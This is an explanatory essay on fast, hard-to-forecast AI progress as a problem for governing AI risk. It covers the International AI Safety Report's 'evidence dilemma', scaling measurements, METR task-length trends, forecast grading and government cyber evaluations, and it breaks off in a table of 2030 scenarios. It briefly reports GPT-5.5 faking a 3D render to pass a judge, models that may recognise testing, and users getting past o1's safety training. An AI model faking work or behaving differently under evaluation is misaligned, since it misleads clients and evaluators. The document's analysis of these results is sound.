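# Rapid and unpredictable AI progress as a problem for managing AI risk

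## What the International AI Safety Report says about the speed of AI progress

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, which is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. Each full edition covers what the technology can do, what risks it brings, and how developers and governments can manage them. The report describes timing as one of several obstacles to managing these risks. General-purpose AI has advanced quickly, sometimes in ways experts did not expect, while major laws take years to write and evidence of harm is slow to collect. A rule may no longer fit the technology when it takes effect, and officials may have to choose a policy before anyone knows how serious a risk is.

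The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support it. As host, the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, to deliver the report, and the UK's AI Safety Institute housed the secretariat (UK government, 2025). *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on Bengio's website, explains that the report was modelled on the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was published on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, and 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated its advisory panel. The experts had full control of the content and recommended no policies.

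The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI. It defines an AI model as the trained mathematical core and an AI system as the product built around it, so GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. A model counts as general-purpose if it can do many kinds of task or if developers can adapt it to do them. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, qualifies because the tasks within its field vary enough. The report excludes narrow AI, which does one job or a few similar ones. It focuses on general-purpose AI partly because this kind had advanced faster than others, so its argument about speed does not automatically apply to narrow systems, such as one that only reads X-rays.

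### The argument in section 3.2.2

The argument takes up two paragraphs, under point A of a section on societal obstacles to managing risk. Three other obstacles follow: competitive pressure among developers, companies that grow too important to fail, and the difficulty of assigning legal liability.

The International AI Safety Report notes that existing rules already cover some uses of general-purpose AI, and that the EU, China, the US and Canada had all started or finished work on new regulation or standards. Gaps remain, especially around new capabilities. Regulators tend to fill these gaps reactively, drafting rules only after a capability has appeared and somebody has noticed a problem. The market keeps changing in the meantime, and the report warns that a fix may already be outdated by the time it takes effect.

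The International AI Safety Report offers social media as a precedent, citing critics who say that problems such as data privacy grew faster than policymakers could deal with them. This is thin support, since it leaves open whether the rules failed because they came late or because legislators could not agree on what to put in them. The report concludes only that policymakers need regulation flexible enough to survive technological change, and it does not explain in this passage how to write it.

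The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. When AI advances quickly and unexpectedly, they often have to weigh the benefits and risks of the next advance without much scientific evidence. Acting early on weak evidence may lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and after a sudden leap in capabilities it may be too late to mitigate the risk at all.

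As stated, the two harms are unequal, because legislators can repeal a needless rule but can't undo a disaster. On that reading, the passage leans towards early action, although the contributors never recommend it. However, bad laws are often hard to repeal, and the 2026 edition took account of a similar objection.

The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report gives the example of academic cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The report argues that the faster a risk emerges, the less a reactive response can achieve and the more valuable preparation becomes. It adds that while the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure whether a risk will emerge or has already emerged. The example is fair, with two reservations. First, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so much of the increase in cheating probably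 came from rapid adoption of a new product rather than a jump in what models can do. Second, schools could see the problem and respond afterwards. Waiting would do far more harm with a risk such as AI-assisted biological weapons, where outside researchers also struggle to judge the danger because much of the relevant work is classified.

The International AI Safety Report describes two arrangements that may reduce the dilemma. In one, a company or government decides in advance which safeguard it will apply if new evidence of a risk appears. Nobody has to pay for the safeguard before there is a reason to use it, and the response can come sooner because the company or government has already decided what to do. In the other, developers must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, so a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the safeguard.

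Both depend on good tests, and contributors to the 2025 edition describe an "evaluation gap", in which safety evaluations are not thorough enough for the frameworks that rely on them. Users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release. If a test misses a dangerous capability, the promised safeguard is not applied. On evidence of safety before release, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already concluded that existing methods could not prove a system safe.

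### The Chair's note on o3

Point A does not mention inference scaling, which means letting a trained model use more computation on each problem. The connection between the two comes from a note that Bengio, as Chair, placed near the front of the 2025 edition. Footnotes to the summary statements of the evidence dilemma refer to this note.

Writing of the report ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI shared early results for a new model, o3, on several benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing AI systems. o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest benchmarks in programming, abstract reasoning and science, and on some of these it beat many, but not all, human experts. Bengio wrote that it achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently.

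Bengio took the results as evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even increase, and as a suggestion that inference scaling could overcome some earlier limits. The method makes a model more expensive to use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model called R1, which Bengio took as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down. There was no public information about how o3 performed in real-world use, and nothing confirmed or ruled out major new dangers. Bengio asked readers to read every risk assessment in the edition bearing in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote it.

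This made the report an example of the problem it describes. Dozens of experts had spent about a year describing the state of the technology, and one company's announcement made part of that description outdated in the 55 days between the end of writing and publication. The evidence also arrived in the order that makes the dilemma hard, with benchmark scores available immediately and no evidence about harm. OpenAI was not listed among the companies that reviewed the draft, but probably no company would have told outside reviewers about an unreleased model.

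The episode supports only limited conclusions. The report's executive summary describes inference scaling as a new and promising kind of scaling, so the surprise was how far it had already advanced. Any long document with a cut-off date will miss the latest news, whatever the field, and a set of test scores cannot show that a law has failed.

This argument combines three claims: that progress is fast, that it is hard to predict, and that policy falls behind as a result. Some could be true and others false. Fast progress would not make a rule outdated if legislators could foresee it and draft the rule accordingly. Unpredictable progress would do less damage if it were slow, because there would be time to correct mistakes. Even if progress is both fast and unpredictable, governments and companies might still respond in time. If they don't, the speed of AI may not be the reason, since lobbying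 and disagreement about aims can also delay a law.

The International AI Safety Report treats the rapid progress of recent years as established. In 2019 the best language model could not reliably write a coherent paragraph, and the report estimated that the computation developers used to train leading models had since grown about fourfold a year. Its contributors disagreed about the future and wrote that further advances could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. The evidence dilemma therefore exists as long as policymakers cannot rule out continued fast progress when they have to decide, even if progress later slows.

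### How the argument changed after January 2025

In October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* team published the first of two Key Updates, short reports that appear between full editions. According to its foreword (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication, and significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. The second Key Update, published in November, covers technical safeguards and risk management.

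Bengio and the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, explained this more fully in an opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025). In January, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were new and their implications were uncertain. By October, millions of people used them every day. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, the best systems had gone from about 5% correct at the start of the year to about 25%. The three also worried that people come to see each advance as normal and then find it hard to judge how fast AI is progressing.

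More frequent reports can shorten only the delay between evidence becoming available and being reported. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that effects on productivity take time to appear, and that researchers then need more time to collect and analyse the data. A team that publishes every few months can keep up with benchmark scores, but it cannot speed up studies of how AI has affected people's jobs or health.

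The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 with new forecasts and scenarios. Its stated aim is to help policymakers navigate the evidence dilemma, which the earlier edition treated as one obstacle among several. It drops subjects such as privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, on the grounds that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. The United States nominated a panel member for the 2025 edition but is not on the 2026 panel list.

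The report also changed how it describes the two sides of the dilemma, acting early and waiting. The 2025 edition warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition warns that they might be "ineffective or even harmful", and its executive summary adds that ineffective interventions can become entrenched. The main statements of the dilemma no longer warn that waiting could make mitigation impossible, only that it "could leave society vulnerable". These small edits present the two risks as closer in severity and remove much of the earlier lean towards acting early.

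The 2026 edition also gives a broader explanation of the dilemma, which the 2025 edition attributed to the pace and unpredictability of advances. In section 3.1 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort ten challenges into four groups and trace the dilemma mainly to two of the groups: information that developers keep to themselves and gaps in scientific understanding. Market failures and weak coordination between institutions make it worse. If secrecy causes part of the dilemma, disclosure rules and incident reporting could ease it even if AI kept advancing as fast as before, and a slowdown alone would not end it.

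Section 3.1 still discusses speed, as a problem for law. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Some rules apply to a model only if its developer used more than a certain amount of computation to train it. But developers can now improve results by using more computation when the model answers, which is called inference scaling, so a threshold on training may miss models that it should catch. The International AI Safety Report says only that inference scaling may challenge such thresholds. This is still a much better example than social media, because it identifies a particular kind of rule and a particular technical change that could undercut it.

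The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, later made a similar argument. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The panel wrote that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but that by the time the evidence exists it might be too late. It also calls this an evidence dilemma, although its statement does not mention the downsides of acting too early. The panel has no mandate to prescribe policy, but in the press release from the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act together "and without delay".

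The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is blunter about governments than the 2025 report, which says that governance efforts "can struggle to keep pace". The panel states that traditional policymaking "has not been able to" do so. Just before that sentence, it makes a loose comparison of adoption speeds, noting that the World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion users and ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million.

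The panel's more useful addition is its argument that measurement, like government, lags behind AI capabilities. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. Models can memorise published answers, and some may recognise when they are being tested. Many benchmarks have become too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one; on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel's responses are research into the inner workings of models, monitoring after release, and tests in which models carry out tasks in changing environments. On this basis it judges the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". These measures would produce evidence sooner but would not shorten the time a legislature takes to act on it, so the judgement covers only part of the argument that Bengio and the others made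 in 2025.

The panel is not an independent check on that argument either. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other members, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, also worked on the 2025 edition. Given this overlap, one would expect the documents to agree, so their agreement adds little to the evidence for any of the three claims.

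## Evidence from measurements of scaling

Progress in general-purpose AI depends heavily on three inputs that researchers have tracked for years. Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Training data is the text and other material the model learns from. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If it triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

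The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report estimated that, for leading models, compute was growing about 4x a year, data 2.5x and algorithmic efficiency 3x. The 2026 edition raised the compute estimate to 5x and kept the data estimate at 2.5x. It gave a range of 2x to 6x for efficiency because the available studies did not support a narrower one.

Small differences between these rates matter because they compound. Growth of 4x a year gives 64x in three years and about 16,000x in seven. The 2025 edition projected 100x the compute of 2023's largest models by the end of 2026, and 10,000x by 2030. These round figures roughly fit the 4x rate, given that the exact result depends on the starting month in 2023. At 5x a year, compute grows about 3,000x in five years, compared with about 1,000x at the older rate of 4x. The 2026 edition projects 3,000x by 2030 if the trend continues, but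 its chapter summary gives 125x, which is only three years' growth at 5x.

Growth in compute and growth in efficiency also multiply each other. On the 2025 estimates, compute grows 4x a year and efficiency grows 3x, which together are equivalent to 12x as much compute each year. The 2026 estimates imply anything from 10x to 30x a year. After three years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 27, so two people who agree that progress is fast could still disagree enormously about how fast. This arithmetic is crude because an efficiency gain on one kind of model may not carry over to another.

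### What could slow the growth

Both editions judged that compute could keep growing at about its recent rate until roughly 2030. They named four possible bottlenecks.

Data may run short before other inputs to training do. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of high-quality text, and some training sets are already close to that size. If training sets keep growing 2.5x a year, even a stock ten times larger would last only another two and a half years. Video could supply far more tokens, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph of text. Developers can also train models on text written by other models. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but less well elsewhere, because errors can build up from one generation of models to the next.

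Chips and power look less restrictive, at least until 2030. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, but the 2026 edition estimated that production could support training runs 100,000x larger than GPT-4's, ten times what the trend requires. The largest runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, up from the previous edition's estimate of 1 to 5 gigawatts. The US will probably be able to support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so the top of the new range may be out of reach.

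Whether there will be enough capital is harder to judge. The compute for a leading training run cost about $500 million when the 2026 edition came out. A dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year, so compute can grow 4x a year only if spending roughly triples. After five years at that rate, a leading run would cost more than $100 billion. Companies have announced data centre investments on that scale, but they also need those data centres to serve customers and run experiments. If revenue disappoints, investors could stop funding this growth well before it reaches physical limits.

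All four bottlenecks are fairly visible in advance. A government can count chip factories and power stations, and nobody builds either in secret in a few weeks. Training compute comes closer than anything else in this section to being fast but predictable.

### Scaling laws and what they leave out

Developers keep paying for larger training runs partly because of scaling laws, which are measured regularities linking a model's average performance to its size, data and compute. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes and plot each one's loss against the compute used. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word in a text, so lower is better. The points fall close to a smooth curve of the form

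L = E + A / C^b

where L is the loss, C is the compute, E is a floor that more compute cannot remove, and A and b are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law. If both axes are logarithmic and one subtracts the floor, the curve becomes a straight line.

The exponent b is small, so reducing the loss takes a lot more compute. If b is 0.05, ten times more compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that part of the loss takes about a million times more compute. The returns diminish steeply but at a predictable rate, so a company can plan around them.

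Scaling laws have held over million-fold or greater increases in compute. But they are patterns in past data, and no accepted theory guarantees that they will continue beyond the range researchers have measured. A model can also improve as predicted without succeeding as a product. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved about as much as scaling laws implied.

The bigger limitation for managing risk is that loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, very little of which depends on any one skill, such as adding large numbers or finding a flaw in a program. A model could acquire such a skill with hardly any visible effect on its loss. So a developer may be able to use the curve to forecast quite accurately how well the next model will predict text, while learning almost nothing about whether it will be able to break into a company's network.

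### The dispute over emergent capabilities

An emergent capability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Some researchers use the term only when the capability also appears suddenly, and much of the dispute about emergence is over whether that happens.

Sceptics argue that the choice of metric produces some of the jumps. For example, a test of addition with ten-digit answers might give credit only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, a model with 80% accuracy per digit gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. This rises to 35% at 90% accuracy per digit, and to 90% at 99%. Steady improvement in accuracy per digit as models scale can therefore look like a late, fast jump in ability when only whole answers are scored.

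The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it helps policymakers less than they might hope. Harm often depends on completing the whole task. For example, a forger who gets only 80% of a signature right has failed. A gradual score also gives warning only if someone chose it beforehand and knew what level would matter. And some jumps come from changes in how people use models. Models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, and nobody could have predicted that improvement from a curve of performance against model size.

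Researchers have tried to predict these capabilities, with mixed results. The 2025 edition reported some progress, and the 2026 edition concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the new methods would make emergence easier to forecast. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has had discouraging results with the simpler method of extending a trend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, the institute's estimate was 4.7 months. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two new models then beat both trends, and the institute could not say whether they were outliers or the start of a faster trend.

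### Inference scaling

Inference scaling works in two main ways, and systems often combine them.

One method is to have a reasoning model write more intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Models learn to do this well through reinforcement learning. The developer sets problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at splitting up a problem, trying an approach and dropping it if it fails. A user can then give the model room for more of these steps by allowing it more tokens.

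The other way is to sample many answers and choose one. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one is right. It can be hard to tell which one is right. A programmer can run tests on each answer, and a mathematician can use proof-checking software. If no such check exists, a system can take the most common answer, but that answer may be wrong.

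Gains from inference scaling are often roughly logarithmic, so each equal improvement costs several times more than the last. For example, a hypothetical model might score 40% at $1 per problem and gain ten points for every tenfold increase in spending. It would then reach 50% at $10, 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. This limits what most users will pay for, but it may not stop a wealthy attacker. Prices also fall quickly. Generating a million words at the level of GPT-3 cost about $25 in 2022 and about $1 in 2023. Another fall of that size would cut the price of the 70% score from $1,000 to $40 per problem.

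Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied greatly between models and the test used only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also rose about 12 points, with a nearly 80-fold increase in budget. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a budget more than 600 times larger added 0.3 points. Nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, also added only 0.3 points.

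The same experiments show that resubmitting helped more when answers could be checked. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and counted a success if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. Counting any correct submission as a success is generous, because a user without an answer key would not know which submission to trust.

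Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, partly because they solved harder problems there. A safety test with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate a new model more than it did the old one. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models' scores were still rising when the test stopped at 50 million tokens. A regulator who asks what a model can do needs to specify how much somebody is willing to spend on running it.

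The First Key Update concluded that reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of use had driven many of the biggest gains of 2025, more than larger models had. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the best score rose from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60% by mid-2025. Building larger models still mattered, and the four largest training runs up to then all produced models released in 2025. Only nine months earlier, the 2025 edition had attributed recent progress mainly to better algorithms and to more compute and data in the first stage of training, and had mentioned the newer method as promising.

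The main source of improvement changed while compute kept growing much as expected, and this is better evidence for unpredictability than any of the growth rates. The change also makes bottlenecks less reassuring, because a shortage of data or power for larger training runs need not stop progress if developers can get more out of the models they have. For example, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks.

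### A test of sudden jumps

The AI Security Institute has built simulated company networks and measured whether models can take them over without human help. Its results are a fairly direct test of the claim that capabilities can increase suddenly.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
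| May | Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate route through it. An attack takes 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had completed the attack before April, but the step counts in the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* make the first completion look much less sudden. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. On this network, sceptics are largely right that the apparent jump comes from the choice of metric.

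Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so success on it is harder to explain away. The institute spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, though an unrelated technical fault ended one GPT-6 Astra run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

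The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result therefore doesn't show whether the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real, monitored company.

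These conditions matter less for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed. A better objection is that the published result records only success or failure. GPT-5.6 Sol may have completed most of the task, and the institute accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Results from another tester, the security company Irregular, support a middle position. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on separate hacking skills. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. Modest gains in separate skills can greatly increase the success rate on a long task. If an attack needs 20 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each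 step 85% of the time completes the whole attack about 4% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time.

The underlying skills may well have improved gradually even though the ability to complete an attack arrived within months, and that quick arrival is what matters to a company with a similar network. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which illustrates that testers do not share one standard for a well-defended system.

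### Whether benchmarks overstate progress

All of this evidence comes from tests, and good scores often fail to carry over into useful work. The First Key Update reported that rephrasing benchmark questions lowered some scores by up to 65%. If benchmark scores rise much faster than practical ability, progress may be slower than it looks and policymakers may have more time.

The Remote Labor Index is a good test of this objection because it uses real paid freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

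When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and between 17.9% and 21.3% for three other models.

Part of the rise came from better use of the models. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer ones professional software, up to 24 hours for each project and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. Customers can do the same, so the gain is real, but not all of it comes from the models themselves. Scores also depend on who judges the work. An automated judge that the center tried gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake the render of a bathroom it was supposed to model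 in 3D, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

The objection is right about the level of ability, since Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools but falls short of a professional on more than half of these projects. However, the best score on realistic work rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so the objection is wrong about the speed of progress, at least on these projects.

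The index is also little help in predicting which jobs AI will be able to do next. In coding, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern across its freelance projects. In minutes, models finished some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

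## Evidence from forecasts compared with results

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report projected AI progress to 2030 by extending a measured trend, citing expert surveys and describing four scenarios. It forecast substantial gains but said researchers could not reliably predict when specific capabilities would appear. Some of its forecasts could be checked by December 2026, but most run to 2027 or 2030.

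### Extending the trend in task length

The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR published results for 12 models released since 2019 on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The tasks took people between two seconds and eight hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). For most tasks, METR measures length by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of the successful attempts. According to a review on emptysqua.re, the models had no time limit and failed only by submitting a wrong answer.

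For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% task length of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% task length was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. These two points put k at about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of under four minutes, and 99% on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much the choice of success rate matters.

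Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months, and that the length at an 80% success rate had grown at a similar rate. Using the 80% measure, the 2026 edition estimated that the best models could complete tasks of about 30 minutes, and projected that they would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continued.

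That projection is very sensitive to the doubling time. Going from 30 minutes to a 40-hour week is an 80-fold increase, or 6.3 doublings. This would take about 44 months if each doubling takes seven months, and about 25 months if each takes four. From the end of 2025, models would reach week-long tasks in August 2029 on the slower trend and in January 2028 on the faster one. A government that plans on the slower trend could have over a year and a half less to prepare than it expected.

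So far the faster trend has been closer to the results. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that task length had doubled every 196 days over the whole period and every 131 days since 2023. The writer Benjamin Todd graded 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He reports that the 80% task length reached three hours in April. Two months earlier, the 2026 edition had projected several hours by 2027.

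*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the week is the task length at 50% success, METR's usual headline figure, and the ratio between the lengths at 50% and 80% success is still about what it was for GPT-5, the length at 80% success would be around seven hours. That is well ahead of the trend in the 2026 edition, but still short of the several days it projected for 2030.

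### How far to trust the task lengths

The exact lengths are uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% length of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but in March considered this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

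The rate of growth is more robust than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

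A doubling of the 50% length may also represent different amounts of progress at different lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some earlier growth may therefore look more impressive than it was. This cannot explain the growth since GPT-5, because GPT-5's 50% length was already well past 30 minutes.

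METR's tasks are also much tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and software can check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Naam extrapolates from a benchmark index to estimate an 80% task length of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make that figure about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gap is 33-fold.

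An 80% success rate is a harsh standard for real work, because some tasks may be impossible for anyone. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80%. The gap is smaller at lower success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. METR's figure, probably for a 50% success rate, is a work week, which is still 10 to 20 times as long. Naam also finds that task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, METR's trend will become a worse guide to real work each year.

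### What forecasters expected

The 2026 edition cited a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. According to Todd, the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, passing the 2030 forecast about four years early.

The survey and the reported scores may cover different problems. The 2026 edition says that the survey covered undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems, while Todd does not specify which problems the scores cover. Todd, who joined the institute's panel in August 2025, forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most. That is hard to reconcile with an expert median of 55% a year later, unless the questions differed or the panel expected a very large jump. Even if the problems differed, the median forecast was probably still inaccurate,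 because FrontierMath's other problems are harder than the undergraduate ones.

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with results. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. However, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern" by September, meeting a target it had announced a year earlier.

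| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% task length | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

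The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd is a fairly candid judge of these forecasts but not a neutral one, having argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Todd also chose which forecasts to grade, and a different selection gives a different picture. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the loudest public predictions about AI. By August, five had been settled, and four of those had predicted progress too early. The four include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human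 by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Loud predictions are likely to be bold, so this sample probably leans towards forecasts that were too early.

*AI 2027*, a more careful forecast that describes AI progress from 2025 to 2027 in detail, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75%, a pace at which progress they expected in 12 months would take 16. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

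### Four scenarios for 2030

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed four scenarios with the team behind the 2026 edition. The OECD considered all four plausible.

| Scenario | What it assumes | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Current methods reach hard limits after 2025, or investment falls sharply | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help |
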